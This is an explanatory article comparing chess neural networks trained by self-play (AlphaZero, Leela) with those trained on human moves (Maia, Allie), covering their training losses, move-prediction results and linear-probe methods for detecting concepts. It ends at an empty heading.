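# Whether chess networks trained on human games learn different concepts from those trained by self-play

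## Two ways to train a chess network

A chess network is a neural network that takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the game's result. Researchers train them in two main ways. In self-play training, a program plays games against itself, and the network learns from the program's search and from how the games end. This method has produced programs that no human can beat. In human-move training, also called imitation learning, the network learns to predict the move a person played in a given position. This method has produced programs that play like club players and make the same kinds of mistakes.

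Researchers have found concepts that any chess player would recognise, such as pins and threats to the queen, in both kinds of network. The two may still have learned some different concepts, because their training differs. A self-play network uses no human games, while a human-move network is trained on millions of them, and its move training doesn't favour winning moves over popular ones.

### What goes in and what comes out

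AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, set the pattern that most later chess networks follow. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its input as a stack of 8×8 grids, with one cell per square. One grid marks the player's own pawns, another marks the player's knights, and so on for each type of piece on each side. The stack covers the current position and the seven before it, and further grids record castling rights and other rule-related information, for a total of 119. The input does not include pins, threats or the relative values of the pieces, so the network must compute any such information it holds from the placement of the pieces.

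The network has two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each of 4,672 combinations of starting square and movement, with illegal moves set to zero. The value forecasts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). Some later networks return separate probabilities for win, draw and loss in place of this single value. The network has many layers between its input and outputs, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and researchers look for concepts in them.

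### Search and playing strength

A program can play chess by choosing the move with the highest policy probability, but AlphaZero runs a tree search before each move. It tries out sequences of moves and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. Each trial, or simulation, starts from the current position and moves down the tree, preferring moves that have a high policy probability, have led to good values so far, and have not yet been visited often. When it reaches a new position, the program includes the network's value for it in the averages of the moves that led there.

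Suppose the policy favours taking a pawn with the queen. After a few simulations, the search finds the reply that captures the queen, the average value of the pawn capture drops, and later simulations try other moves. The number of visits to each move then gives new move probabilities, which are usually better than the policy's original ones.

Elo ratings measure how strong chess players are. A player's rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and a win against a higher-rated opponent raises it more. Only differences between ratings are meaningful. In the standard formula, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$ per game, counting a draw as half a point. The expected score is about 0.76 for a gap of 200 points and about 0.91 for a gap of 400.

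Human ratings run from roughly 500 to 3000. On Lichess, the website that supplies the games for the human-move networks described below, the average rating in 2020 was 1525, and one player in ten was rated above 2000. Ratings from separate pools of players aren't directly comparable, so a program rated 2700 on its developers' internal scale could be much stronger or weaker than a person rated 2700.

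Even a very small amount of search helps. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a network that scored 2374 Elo when it played its top policy move. When the program tried every legal move once and played the one with the best resulting value, the network scored 2466, and the share of chess puzzles it solved rose from 93.5% to 97.2%. Each rating has a margin of error of nearly 40 points, so the size of the rating gain is uncertain. AlphaZero used much more search in training, running 800 simulations for every move.

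### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero-style self-play training starts with a network whose weights are random, so its policy and value outputs are meaningless. The program uses this network to play a complete game against itself, running a search before every move. It stores the move probabilities the search produced for each position and, when the game ends, the result.

Training then adjusts the weights so that the policy comes closer to the search's probabilities and the value comes closer to the game's actual result. The policy thus learns to approximate in one pass the result of a search that uses several hundred evaluations. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games, and the cycle repeats. Each small improvement in the network improves the search, which then produces better training targets.

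Silver and colleagues ran this loop for 44 million games of chess, over about nine hours on several thousand specialised chips. AlphaZero's rating passed that of Stockfish, the reigning computer champion, after four hours. It used no human games, yet during training it came to play each of the twelve openings most popular among human players. This is a first hint that some chess knowledge may come from the game itself.

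DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so researchers elsewhere mostly use Leela Chess Zero, an open-source recreation begun in 2018. Volunteers generate its self-play games on their own computers. "Leela" refers to a family of networks. The early ones are convolutional, which build up features from neighbouring squares, while recent ones are transformers, in which information can pass between any two squares in a single step.

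Recent Leela networks also tend to learn from stored games, which avoids generating new ones, the part of the loop that takes the most computation. For example, Monroe and colleagues trained theirs on games from an April 2024 Leela run. This still counts as self-play training because the targets are the search's choices and the results of a program's games against itself, even if an earlier network played those games.

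### Maia and the switch to human games

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, which uses Leela's network design but learns from games between people on Lichess instead of self-play games. Its policy is trained to predict the single move the person played, good or bad, and its value is trained to predict the result of that game. Maia predicts moves without search, because searching made its predictions of human moves less accurate.

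Players of different strengths choose different moves, so the team trained nine separate networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network learned from 12 million games. The team left out the fastest formats and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock, because people short of time often play more or less at random.

Maia and Leela differ in size as well as in the games used to train them. An original Maia network has about 10 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), whereas a convolutional Leela network that Monroe and colleagues used as a baseline has 195 million. A concept found only in the larger network may therefore be there because of the network's size. Isolating the effect of the training regime would require two networks with the same architecture, size, inputs and test positions, and such pairs are rare.

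Two successors to Maia take the player's rating as an input. The nine original networks were trained separately, and their predictions were inconsistent across ratings. They could predict a good move at one level, a blunder at the next, and then the good move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with one network, trained on 169 million games, that receives both players' ratings along with the position. Researchers can now hold the position and the weights fixed, change the rating from 1100 to 1900, and see how the predicted move changes. This is called skill conditioning.

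Monroe and colleagues introduced Maia-3, a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit. It represents a rating as a point on a line between a "weak" and a "strong" setting, both learned in training, so ratings can vary continuously instead of being grouped into bands. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) calls Maia-3 the strongest published predictor of human moves, but reports a somewhat more accurate network that also takes time pressure into account.

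Monroe and colleagues' Leela network has the same basic design as Maia-3, so the two are more closely matched than the original Maia and Leela were. But the largest Maia-3 has 79 million parameters, while the Leela network has 191 million, and only Maia-3 takes players' ratings as input.

The networks also differ in how much of the game's history they receive. The original Maia took in the previous twelve half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side), according to the 2020 paper, although Monroe and colleagues list it as having no history. Maia-2 receives only the current position, and Maia-3 also receives the seven positions before it. This difference matters for concepts because a network with history can infer what a player has been trying to do from earlier play as well as from the current position.

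Researchers in this area often use Stockfish, the program that AlphaZero overtook, to judge which move was best and how much a mistake weakened a player's position. Stockfish is a conventional engine that relies on very fast search (70 million positions a second in the 2017 match, against AlphaZero's 80 thousand), and it now uses a small neural network to evaluate positions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues converted its scores into winning chances by checking how often people won from positions with each score. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

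### What counts as a concept

In this literature, a concept is a property of a position that researchers can define without reference to any network and then look for in a network's activations. The definition has to be exact enough for a computer to label positions with it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) drew up 172 yes-or-no concepts in *Playing Dumb*, ranging from control of particular squares to king safety. Concepts can also vary by degree, like Stockfish's overall score of the position, which Tang and colleagues looked for inside Maia-2. That score is a concept only in the sense that one program's output can serve as a label for testing another.

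A pinned knight is a simple example of a static concept, one that can be identified from the current position alone. If a black knight is on e5, with the black king behind it on e8, a white rook on e1 and nothing else on the file, the knight may not move because that would expose the king to the rook.

A fork that wins the queen is different because the capture has not happened yet. Suppose the black king is on f8, the black queen is on d8, and a white knight on f4 can jump to e6, where no black piece can take it. From e6 the knight attacks both, so Black has to deal with the check, and White then captures the queen. One has to follow the game for three half-moves to establish that White wins the queen.

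Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, defines this kind of fork mechanically as a non-capturing move to an adequately defended square from which the piece attacks both the king and the queen. A network could recognize such a move without any look-ahead. A knight one jump away from a square where it would attack the king and queen is visible on the current board, and a network might learn that arrangement as a pattern, much as an experienced player does. Finding the concept of a fork inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network calculates the moves that follow.

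### Three questions inside one

"Do the two kinds of network learn different concepts?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One possible difference between a self-play network and a network trained on human moves is which concepts they encode. A concept counts as encoded if a simple classifier, trained on the network's activations, can tell whether it is present in a position.

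Another question is whether the networks compute a shared concept differently. Litman's study of Maia-3 suggests what such a difference might look like. He switched off the network's attention heads (the components that move information between squares) one at a time and measured how much each affected the score of a forking move. As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered for knight forks increased by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. The fork was Maia-3's top choice at every rating in these positions, so the computation changed even though the move did not. Quiet moves and even blunders showed a smaller shift, so not all of the change is specific to forks.

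A network uses a concept if changing its internal representation of that concept changes the moves it outputs. It may encode a concept well without using it.

Jiao and colleagues provide the clearest example of a network encoding concepts that it does not always use. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. The classifiers' average accuracy over the 172 concepts was about 96% and hardly changed between ratings, which suggests that the network did not lose track of the concepts at low ratings. Yet Maia-2 chose the best move in only 14.4% of these positions at ratings below 1200, compared with 89.4% between 1800 and 1999.

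The positions were selected because they showed a gap, so the 14.4% figure doesn't indicate how Maia-2 plays in general. But the network does seem to have had the information needed for the better move at the low settings. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves, the share of best moves below 1200 rose to 82.8%.

Moves alone could wrongly suggest that the low-rated Maia-2 lacks the concepts of the high-rated one. Similarly, Leela's stronger play doesn't show that a Maia network lacks Leela's concepts.

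## What each kind of training rewards, and how it shows in play

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets. Human-move training and self-play training use almost the same loss for chess, but their targets come from different sources.

### The two losses

In human-move training, each example consists of a position from a game between people, the move $m$ that the player chose, and the game's result $z$, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the player to move. The network gives that move a probability $p(m)$ and forecasts a result $v$. The loss is

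$$L_{\text{human}} = -\log p(m) + (z - v)^2$$

The first term is the cross-entropy against the human move. It is 0 if the network gave the move a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and about 3 if it gave 0.05. The second term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. McIlroy-Young and colleagues weighted these two terms equally when they trained the original Maia networks. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, added a third term for the time the player spent thinking. Their network, Allie, processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes a sequence of words.

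In self-play training, the search supplies the move target. Let $\pi(a)$ be the share of the search's visits that went to move $a$. In the form given in the textbook *Learning to Play*, with the terms reordered, the loss is

$$L_{\text{self-play}} = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log p(a) + (z - v)^2 + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The sum runs over the available moves. If every visit went to a single move, the sum would reduce to the human-move formula, with the search's move in place of the person's. The last term penalizes large weights $\theta$ to help prevent overfitting.

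Both losses reward good moves only indirectly. Self-play training relies on the search, which gives more visits to moves that lead to better values, while human-move training rewards good moves only to the extent that people choose them.

### A tactic that most players miss

*Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) uses the Greek gift, a well-known bishop sacrifice, to show why evaluating a position often requires calculation. In a typical version, Black has castled, with the king on g8 and a pawn on h7. White has bishops on c1 and d3, a knight on f3, a queen on d1, and a pawn on e5 that keeps Black's knight off f6.

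White can capture the h7 pawn with the bishop, giving check. Once the king takes the bishop, White has lost a bishop for a pawn, and a player who stops calculating there will reject the sacrifice. But the knight can then give check from g5, and the queen can join the attack from h5. When the sacrifice works, White either checkmates or wins material.

Suppose that 10% of club players find the sacrifice, 60% castle, and 30% make a quiet pawn move. Suppose also that a search with 800 simulations visits the sacrifice 720 times and each of the other two moves 40 times. (The numbers are invented, and a real position would have more than three legal moves.)

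A network scores each move and converts the scores into probabilities. With a cross-entropy loss, a small training step changes each move's score in proportion to the move's target probability minus its current probability. The table applies this rule to a partly trained network.

| Move | Current policy | Players' choices | Search visits | Push from human-move loss | Push from self-play loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
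| Castling | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| Bishop takes h7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.10 | +0.70 |
| Quiet pawn move | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.25 |

The human-move loss makes the winning move less likely, because the network currently overestimates how many players will find it. One player in ten finds the move and pushes its score up by 0.80, while the other nine each push it down by 0.20, so the average push is −0.10. Training settles when the policy matches how often players choose each move, at an average loss of about 0.90. The loss on this position can't fall further because players choose different moves.

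The self-play loss raises the sacrifice's probability towards 0.90, and later searches start from a policy that already favours it. This happens only because the search found the tactic. If the policy had given the sacrifice a tiny probability, the search might have run too few simulations on it to see beyond the loss of the bishop. Training on those visit counts would then have kept the probability of a winning move low.

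The value targets also differ. The squared error is smallest when $v$ equals the average result. Suppose club players win 50% of games from this position, draw 5% and lose 45%. A network trained on their games should then forecast 0.05. If the self-play program wins 90%, draws 5% and loses 5%, its network should forecast 0.85. Each forecast would be correct for the games its network was trained on.

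### What changes along with the targets

Replacing self-play games with human games also changes the positions a network sees. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaZero draws its training positions from a rolling queue of recent games. As new games replace older ones, the nearly random games of early training give way to strong ones. Monroe and colleagues trained their Leela network only on games played after the program's strength had levelled off. For Maia-3, in contrast, they sampled Lichess games so that all skill levels had roughly equal weight. Positions with a queen left undefended should be much more common in Maia-3's training games, so Maia-3 should have more opportunity to learn about them.

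Allie is an example of how unfamiliar positions can weaken even basic knowledge. Nobody gave Allie the rules, but its top choice was legal in essentially every position from real games. When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues tested it on games made of random legal moves, its top choice was legal in 96.6% of the positions where the king was in check.

Move targets from a search carry more information than those from human games. A search returns a number for every move, which shows how close the second-best move came to the best. A human game supplies only the move played, and most middlegame positions never recur in the data. To learn that 10% of players would find a sacrifice, the network has to combine evidence from many similar positions, which may lead it to represent what they have in common.

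Human results are also harder to predict. A small network that Monroe and colleagues trained on Leela's games predicted the correct result in 89.0% of test positions, while a Maia-3 network of similar size did so in 62.8% of positions from human games. The test positions were different, but one would expect such a gap if people often fail to win from good positions. Monroe and colleagues also gave Maia-3's result term a weight of only 0.1. Since the policy and value outputs share most of the network, the low weight could reduce the influence of winning and losing on the concepts it learns.

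Finally, networks trained in different ways usually also differ in strength, and the effects of strength can be mistaken for effects of training. McIlroy-Young and colleagues measured how often pairs of networks chose the same move. The strongest version of Leela they tested agreed with the Maia network for 1900-rated players in 63% of positions, but with a much weaker version of Leela in only 48%. The difference in strength between the two self-play networks therefore affected move choice more than the difference in training between the strong Leela and Maia.

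### Why the concepts might be the same

Both kinds of network play by the same rules, with the same pieces and ways to win. A player whose queen is under attack usually moves or protects it, so a network that predicts human moves has to detect the attack. A self-play network has to detect it to avoid losing the queen. Both networks may learn chess players' concepts because those concepts describe things that matter in the game, whoever is playing.

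Predicting human mistakes can require the same knowledge as playing well. To predict that 1900-rated players will find the Greek gift more often than 1100-rated players, a network needs some way of distinguishing positions where the sacrifice works, even when castling is the most likely move.

Allie's value output offers some support for this argument. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues compared its forecasts of the results of human games with Stockfish evaluations that each used a million search steps. The two correlated about equally well with the actual results, even though Allie had learned only from human games and used no search. But Allie had the players' ratings, which Stockfish lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that Allie evaluated the positions themselves equally well.

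If this view is right, researchers should be able to detect concepts such as threats, pins and material balance about equally well in both kinds of network, provided the networks are similar in size and strength. The two networks' concepts should also overlap more as the human-move network learns to predict stronger players, whose choices depend more on how well a move works.

### Why the concepts might differ

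Predicting people's moves also requires information that is of little use for winning. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder. On a test set with equal numbers of blunders and other moves, it was correct 67.7% of the time when given only the position, and 71.7% when also given information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. Some positions therefore have recognisable features that lead people to blunder. Self-play doesn't reward a network for learning those features unless its own search makes mistakes in the same positions.

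Apart from a few rules, such as those on repetition and castling, a player's best move depends only on the current position. Yet when Monroe and colleagues also gave a small Maia-3 network the seven previous positions, its accuracy at predicting human moves rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, with the largest gain for weaker players. They suggest that the earlier positions contain information about the player. If so, self-play would reward a network much less for learning to use that information.

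Self-play training could also produce concepts that training on human moves does not. It reinforces any pattern that helps the program win, even one that no person has noticed. A network trained only to predict human moves or results gains little from a pattern that doesn't affect them. The order of learning can differ too. DeepMind's self-play Go program learned only late in training about ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn early.

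On this view, a human-move network should contain information that helps predict mistakes but not find good moves, while a self-play network should contain information that helps find good moves or forecast its own results but not predict people's moves. The networks could still share many concepts, so a test limited to named concepts such as pins and forks could find close agreement and miss the differences.

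### How an imitator can outplay its teachers

A network trained on human moves can sometimes play better than the people it copies, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on records of Lichess games, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The networks were given only the text of the moves, without a board or the rules. Networks trained on players rated up to 1000 played at around 1500, as did those trained on players rated up to 1300.

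The networks outperformed the best players in their training data only when they nearly always played their most probable move. A setting called temperature controls how often they do this. At a temperature of 1, a network chooses moves in proportion to their probabilities, while at a temperature close to 0, it almost always chooses the top one. In a simplified model, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 provably cannot outperform the best player in its data, because its average performance is the average of the players' performances.

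At a low temperature, the network in effect takes a majority vote among the players it learned from. If ten players would each blunder in a different position, the other nine can outvote the one who blunders each time. Lowering the temperature of the network trained on players rated up to 1000 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Much of that gain came from relatively few positions.

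The vote also requires players who make different mistakes. A third network, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass that rating. In positions common enough to compare, its training data had less varied moves than the data from the two weaker groups. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues think this explains the failure, although three networks are too few to confirm it.

Majority voting would not help with the Greek gift in the earlier example, where 60% of players castle. At a low temperature, the human-move network would almost always castle instead of playing the sacrifice. Voting removes errors peculiar to individual players but keeps those that most players share. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues likewise describe their result as the removal of noise, and say that it is not evidence of solutions beyond human experts.

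Networks trained on human games also seem to fall short of the strongest players they imitate. When Zhang, Jacob and colleagues had Allie play people on Lichess without search, its results against opponents rated about 2500 corresponded to a rating of only 2136. Always choosing the top move, with the rating input set to 2500, raised this to 2260. A network can become stronger than the weak players it imitates or remain much weaker than the strong ones, so the strength of the players in its training data doesn't determine its own.

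### The 2017 comparison in Go

DeepMind compared the two kinds of training in Go while developing AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes two networks with the same architecture, one trained by self-play and the other trained to predict the moves of strong human players. The human-trained network improved faster at first, but the self-play network became much stronger.

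The human-trained network remained better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-play network was better at predicting who would win their games, despite never having trained on a human game. What it had learned about winning therefore applied to games between people, even though it chose moves differently from them.

This result partly supports both views. The self-play network's success at predicting the results of professional games suggests that some knowledge of how to evaluate a position applies no matter who is playing. Its lower accuracy at predicting professional moves could mean that it learned different concepts, or that it learned the same concepts but ranks moves differently. The amount of data may also have mattered, since self-play produced 4.9 million games in the first three days, while an archive of human games has a fixed size.

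### Maia and Leela against human moves

McIlroy-Young and colleagues made a similar comparison in chess, using nine sets of about 500,000 positions each from Lichess games, one set for each rating band from 1100 to 1900. They tested versions of Leela from different stages of its training and measured move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which a program chose the move the person played.

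Leela matched human moves more often as it got stronger. The weakest version listed matched at most 26.3% of human moves in any rating band, and the strongest matched up to 46.0%. Leela's training did not reward agreement with people, so presumably much of the increase came from moves that both Leela and people play because they are good.

But Leela did not pass through the stages of a human player's development as it became stronger. Each version predicted the moves of players at all levels with almost the same accuracy. One intermediate version matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. If it had played like a 1500-rated person, its accuracy should have peaked near 1500.

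The Maia networks predicted human moves most accurately for players near the rating they were trained on. The network trained on 1100-rated players did best on players rated 1200, matching 50.8% of their moves, and the one trained on 1900-rated players did best on that same group, at 52.9%. The worst pairing, the 1900-level network predicting 1100-rated players, still reached 46%, equal to Leela's best result.

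Maia predicted human blunders better than Leela did, as one would expect if it had learned about human error, but it also predicted good moves better. Its lead was about the same in positions with one clearly best move as in positions with several good ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from ordinary preferences, such as which of two equally good developing moves people tend to play first.

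Human-move networks have improved since then. The table gives results on a newer test set of 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for all their moves. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues assembled the test set for Allie, and Monroe and colleagues used it for Maia-3.

| Network | Training | Search | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Maia, nearest rating | Human moves | No | 51.6% |
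| Maia-2 | Human moves | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | General text | No | 53.7% |
| Allie | Human moves | No | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | Human moves | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Human moves | No | 57.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points. The network in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* is somewhat more accurate than Maia-3. The table has no self-play network. Leela's 46.0% is from 2020, and the games, network sizes and architectures have all changed since then, so the difference between that and 57.1% here can't be attributed to training regime alone.

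An accuracy of 57.1% may also be closer to the highest achievable accuracy than it looks. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy for weaker players levels off at around 50%, and argue that those players' moves are simple but inconsistent. Two people with the same rating, or one person on different days, may play different moves in the same position.

Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out. Maia-3 improved most at predicting these players, beating the best earlier network without search by up to five percentage points. Using a larger network also helped several times as much with strong play as with weak play. These results fit the idea that predicting strong players requires more of the knowledge needed to play well, and so more of what a self-play network learns.

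### Does search help to predict people?

Adding search to a human-move network might let it calculate if it can't already. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues added search to Maia, even ten simulations reduced its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, argued that search can help if it stays close to the human policy. At each point in the tree, their search follows the move with the highest value of

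$$Q(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{N(a)+1}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found so far for move $a$, $\tau(a)$ is its probability under the human-move policy, and $N(a)$ is the number of visits it has received. The constant $c$ determines how much the human policy counts. With a very large $c$, the search approximately reproduces that policy. With a very small one, it follows the values and pays little attention to what people usually play. (This use of $c$ is unrelated to the $c$ in the self-play loss.)

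The resulting shares of visits, $\pi(a)$, approximately maximise

$$\sum_a Q(a)\pi(a) - \lambda D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \parallel \pi)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the search's probabilities $\pi$ depart from the human policy $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for this. For a fixed number of simulations, raising $c$ raises the penalty. The search can thus correct the human policy where calculation finds a large difference in value and leave it mostly unchanged elsewhere.

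Jacob and colleagues ran 50 simulations per position with three of the original Maia networks, each predicting the moves of players at its own level. The entries below are move-matching accuracies in percent.

| Network | No search | $c=10$ | $c=5$ | $c=2$ | $c=1$ | $c=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
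| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |

With a suitable $c$, search improved all three, though only slightly for the weakest. With the smallest $c$, it made all three worse. Maia's search may therefore have given too little weight to the human policy, which is a likely explanation for the earlier result. The explanation is incomplete, since the largest loss in the table is 3.7 points, less than the 5 to 10 that McIlroy-Young and colleagues reported.

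The same method raised a Go network's accuracy on professional moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. In both games, search also made the networks much stronger. With some settings, a network using search won more than 90% of its games against the same network without search, and still predicted human moves better. Search can make moves both stronger and more human because good players also calculate ahead.

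Search improved predictions more for stronger players, and the best value of $c$ was lower for them, as one would expect if they plan further ahead and notice smaller differences in value. Search also improved Allie's predictions for players rated 2300 and above, but added only 0.2 points overall. Maia-3 then surpassed Allie without any search, so improving the network can raise accuracy more than search did for Allie. Accuracy figures can't show whether Maia-3 does so by calculating ahead internally or by recognising more patterns.

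### Why different moves need not mean different concepts

The Greek gift example shows how two networks could share a concept and still choose different moves. After training, the human-move policy gives castling 60%, the sacrifice 10% and the pawn move 30%. Adding about 4.7 to the sacrifice's score alone would raise its probability to 92%. Both networks could represent that the sacrifice works and differ only in how strongly this affects its final score.

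A network trained on human moves across many ratings would benefit from combining things in this way, because it must give the sacrifice a low probability for weak players and a higher one for strong players in the same position. Jiao and colleagues' retraining of Maia-2's last layer suggests that Maia-2 works this way, at least in the positions they studied.

Move-matching accuracy also ignores most of a network's output. If people castle 51% of the time and sacrifice 49% of the time, a network that reverses those percentages will get the most popular move wrong, even though its probabilities are nearly right. Another network could give castling 99% and score higher, even though its predictions don't show that people often sacrifice.

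Two networks can choose the same move and still have different concepts. One might play a sacrifice because it fits a familiar pattern, and the other because it calculated the line. If Black had a defence that refuted the sacrifice but left the pattern intact, the first network might still play it while the second might not.

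## How researchers detect a concept inside a network

Two networks can share a concept and still play different moves, so researchers have to look at the networks' activations to compare concepts. They most often read these activations with a simple classifier called a linear probe.

### Fitting a probe

To probe for pinned knights, a researcher first writes a short program that checks a position for a knight pinned to its own king, and runs it on a large collection of positions. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* took positions from 100,000 games in the ChessBase archive and removed duplicates so that no position appeared in both the fitting and test data. Most positions have no pinned knight, so researchers usually keep equal numbers of positions with and without one.

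Next, the researcher runs these positions through the network and records the activations at one layer. AlphaZero's network has 16,384 activations after each of its 20 main blocks. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$g(z) = \sigma(w \cdot z + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the weights and constant that minimise

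$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(g(z_i), c_i\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

over $N$ positions, where $c_i$ is 1 if position $i$ contains the concept and 0 if not. The function $\ell$ measures the prediction error. The AlphaZero study used squared error, while Jiao and colleagues used cross-entropy. For a concept that varies by degree, such as Stockfish's score, the probe leaves out $\sigma$ and predicts the number directly.

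The term $\lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$, the L1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. It drives most weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses relatively few activations. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights trained on 100,000 positions or fewer could fit coincidences in the data. Researchers try several values of $\lambda$ on positions set aside for that purpose, then test the finished probe on positions not used for fitting or tuning. Jiao and colleagues used 70% of their positions for fitting, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

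Researchers keep probes simple because a sufficiently powerful probe could work out for itself, from the placement of the pieces, that a knight is pinned, and its success would then be little evidence about the network. The piece placement determines whether the knight is pinned, so the board already contains all the information about the pin, and a layer can only make that information easier to read.

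### How to score it

Researchers usually score a probe for a yes-or-no concept by its accuracy, the share of test positions it labels correctly. The AlphaZero study rescaled this to $2a - 1$, where $a$ is the accuracy on a balanced test set, so that guessing scores 0, 95% accuracy scores 0.90, and a perfect probe scores 1.

For concepts that vary by degree, researchers use the coefficient of determination:

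$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here $\hat{c}_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. An $r^2$ of 0.75 means the probe's squared errors add up to a quarter of what they would be if it always predicted the average.

Another score, ROC AUC, is the probability that a random position with the concept receives a higher number than a random position without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, and it doesn't depend on the cutoff between yes and no. Jiao and colleagues used it to find individual features in Maia-2 that respond to a concept.

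### When 95% means little

Suppose one team probes a self-play network for the concept "the queen is attacked", and another probes a network trained on human games for the same concept. Both report 95% accuracy, but they used different test positions. The 95% figure is invented.

| | Self-play network | Human-move network |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commoner label | 94% | 50% |
| Probe on the raw board | 94.2% | 70% |
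| Probe on an untrained network | 94.5% | 78% |
| Probe on the trained network | 95% | 95% |

The first team used positions as they occurred in games, and the queen was attacked in only 6% of them. Answering "no" every time would produce 600 mistakes in 10,000 positions, while the probe makes 500. The second team balanced its test set so that the queen was attacked in half the positions. Answering "no" every time would produce 5,000 mistakes in that set, while the probe makes 500.

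The raw-board probe is given the network's input instead of its activations, so it measures how well a linear formula can detect a concept without the network. It does very well on some concepts. It can count pieces almost perfectly, for example, so a probe on the network's activations can hardly do better.

An untrained network has the same architecture but random weights. Its layers still combine information from different squares, and some of those random combinations help a probe. In the example, they raise the accuracy for the human-move network from 70% to 78%. Training adds the last 17 points, less than half of the 45-point gain over guessing.

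To compare the networks, the teams would need to test both on the same positions and report the baselines. The first team's result doesn't show that the self-play network lacks the concept, because the self-play network's probe might score 95% or 80% on the second team's positions.

As another control, the AlphaZero study included probes trained to predict random numbers assigned to the positions. Accurate predictions would have shown that the probes could fit even labels that had nothing to do with chess.

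### What a probe can miss or mistake

A probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept. A probe fitted to find pinned knights might instead respond to a rook on the same file as the enemy king. Testing on new positions won't expose this if the pin and the rook placement usually occur together in those positions too.

A low score is also hard to interpret, because the network may encode the concept in a way that the probe can't detect. Suppose a network has a separate unit for each square, which activates when a queen on that square is threatened. An L1-penalised probe might keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often attacked. It would then miss threats elsewhere and score well below perfect, even though the network encodes threats on every square.

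The researcher's definition of a concept may also be at fault. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared Stockfish's evaluation network with the program's older evaluation formula, which programmers wrote by hand using concepts such as material, mobility and king safety. They fitted linear probes to the network's input and first hidden layer, and every concept was easier to read from the hidden layer. The probe score for "winnable", a term that adjusts for endings that are hard to win, rose more than fourfold from the input to the hidden layer.

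The programmers' definition of king safety matched the network poorly and explained much less of the network's evaluations than of the old formula's. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the two evaluations disagreed and found that the network's evaluation of attacks on the king was often more realistic. The old formula tended to exaggerate the danger from an immediate attack by a rook or queen. They concluded that the network had probably learned a better way to assess king safety, which their probe was not designed to detect.

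The same problem affects any comparison between training regimes, because researchers draw the lists of concepts from human chess knowledge, and probes can only detect concepts on those lists.

### Testing probes against playing strength

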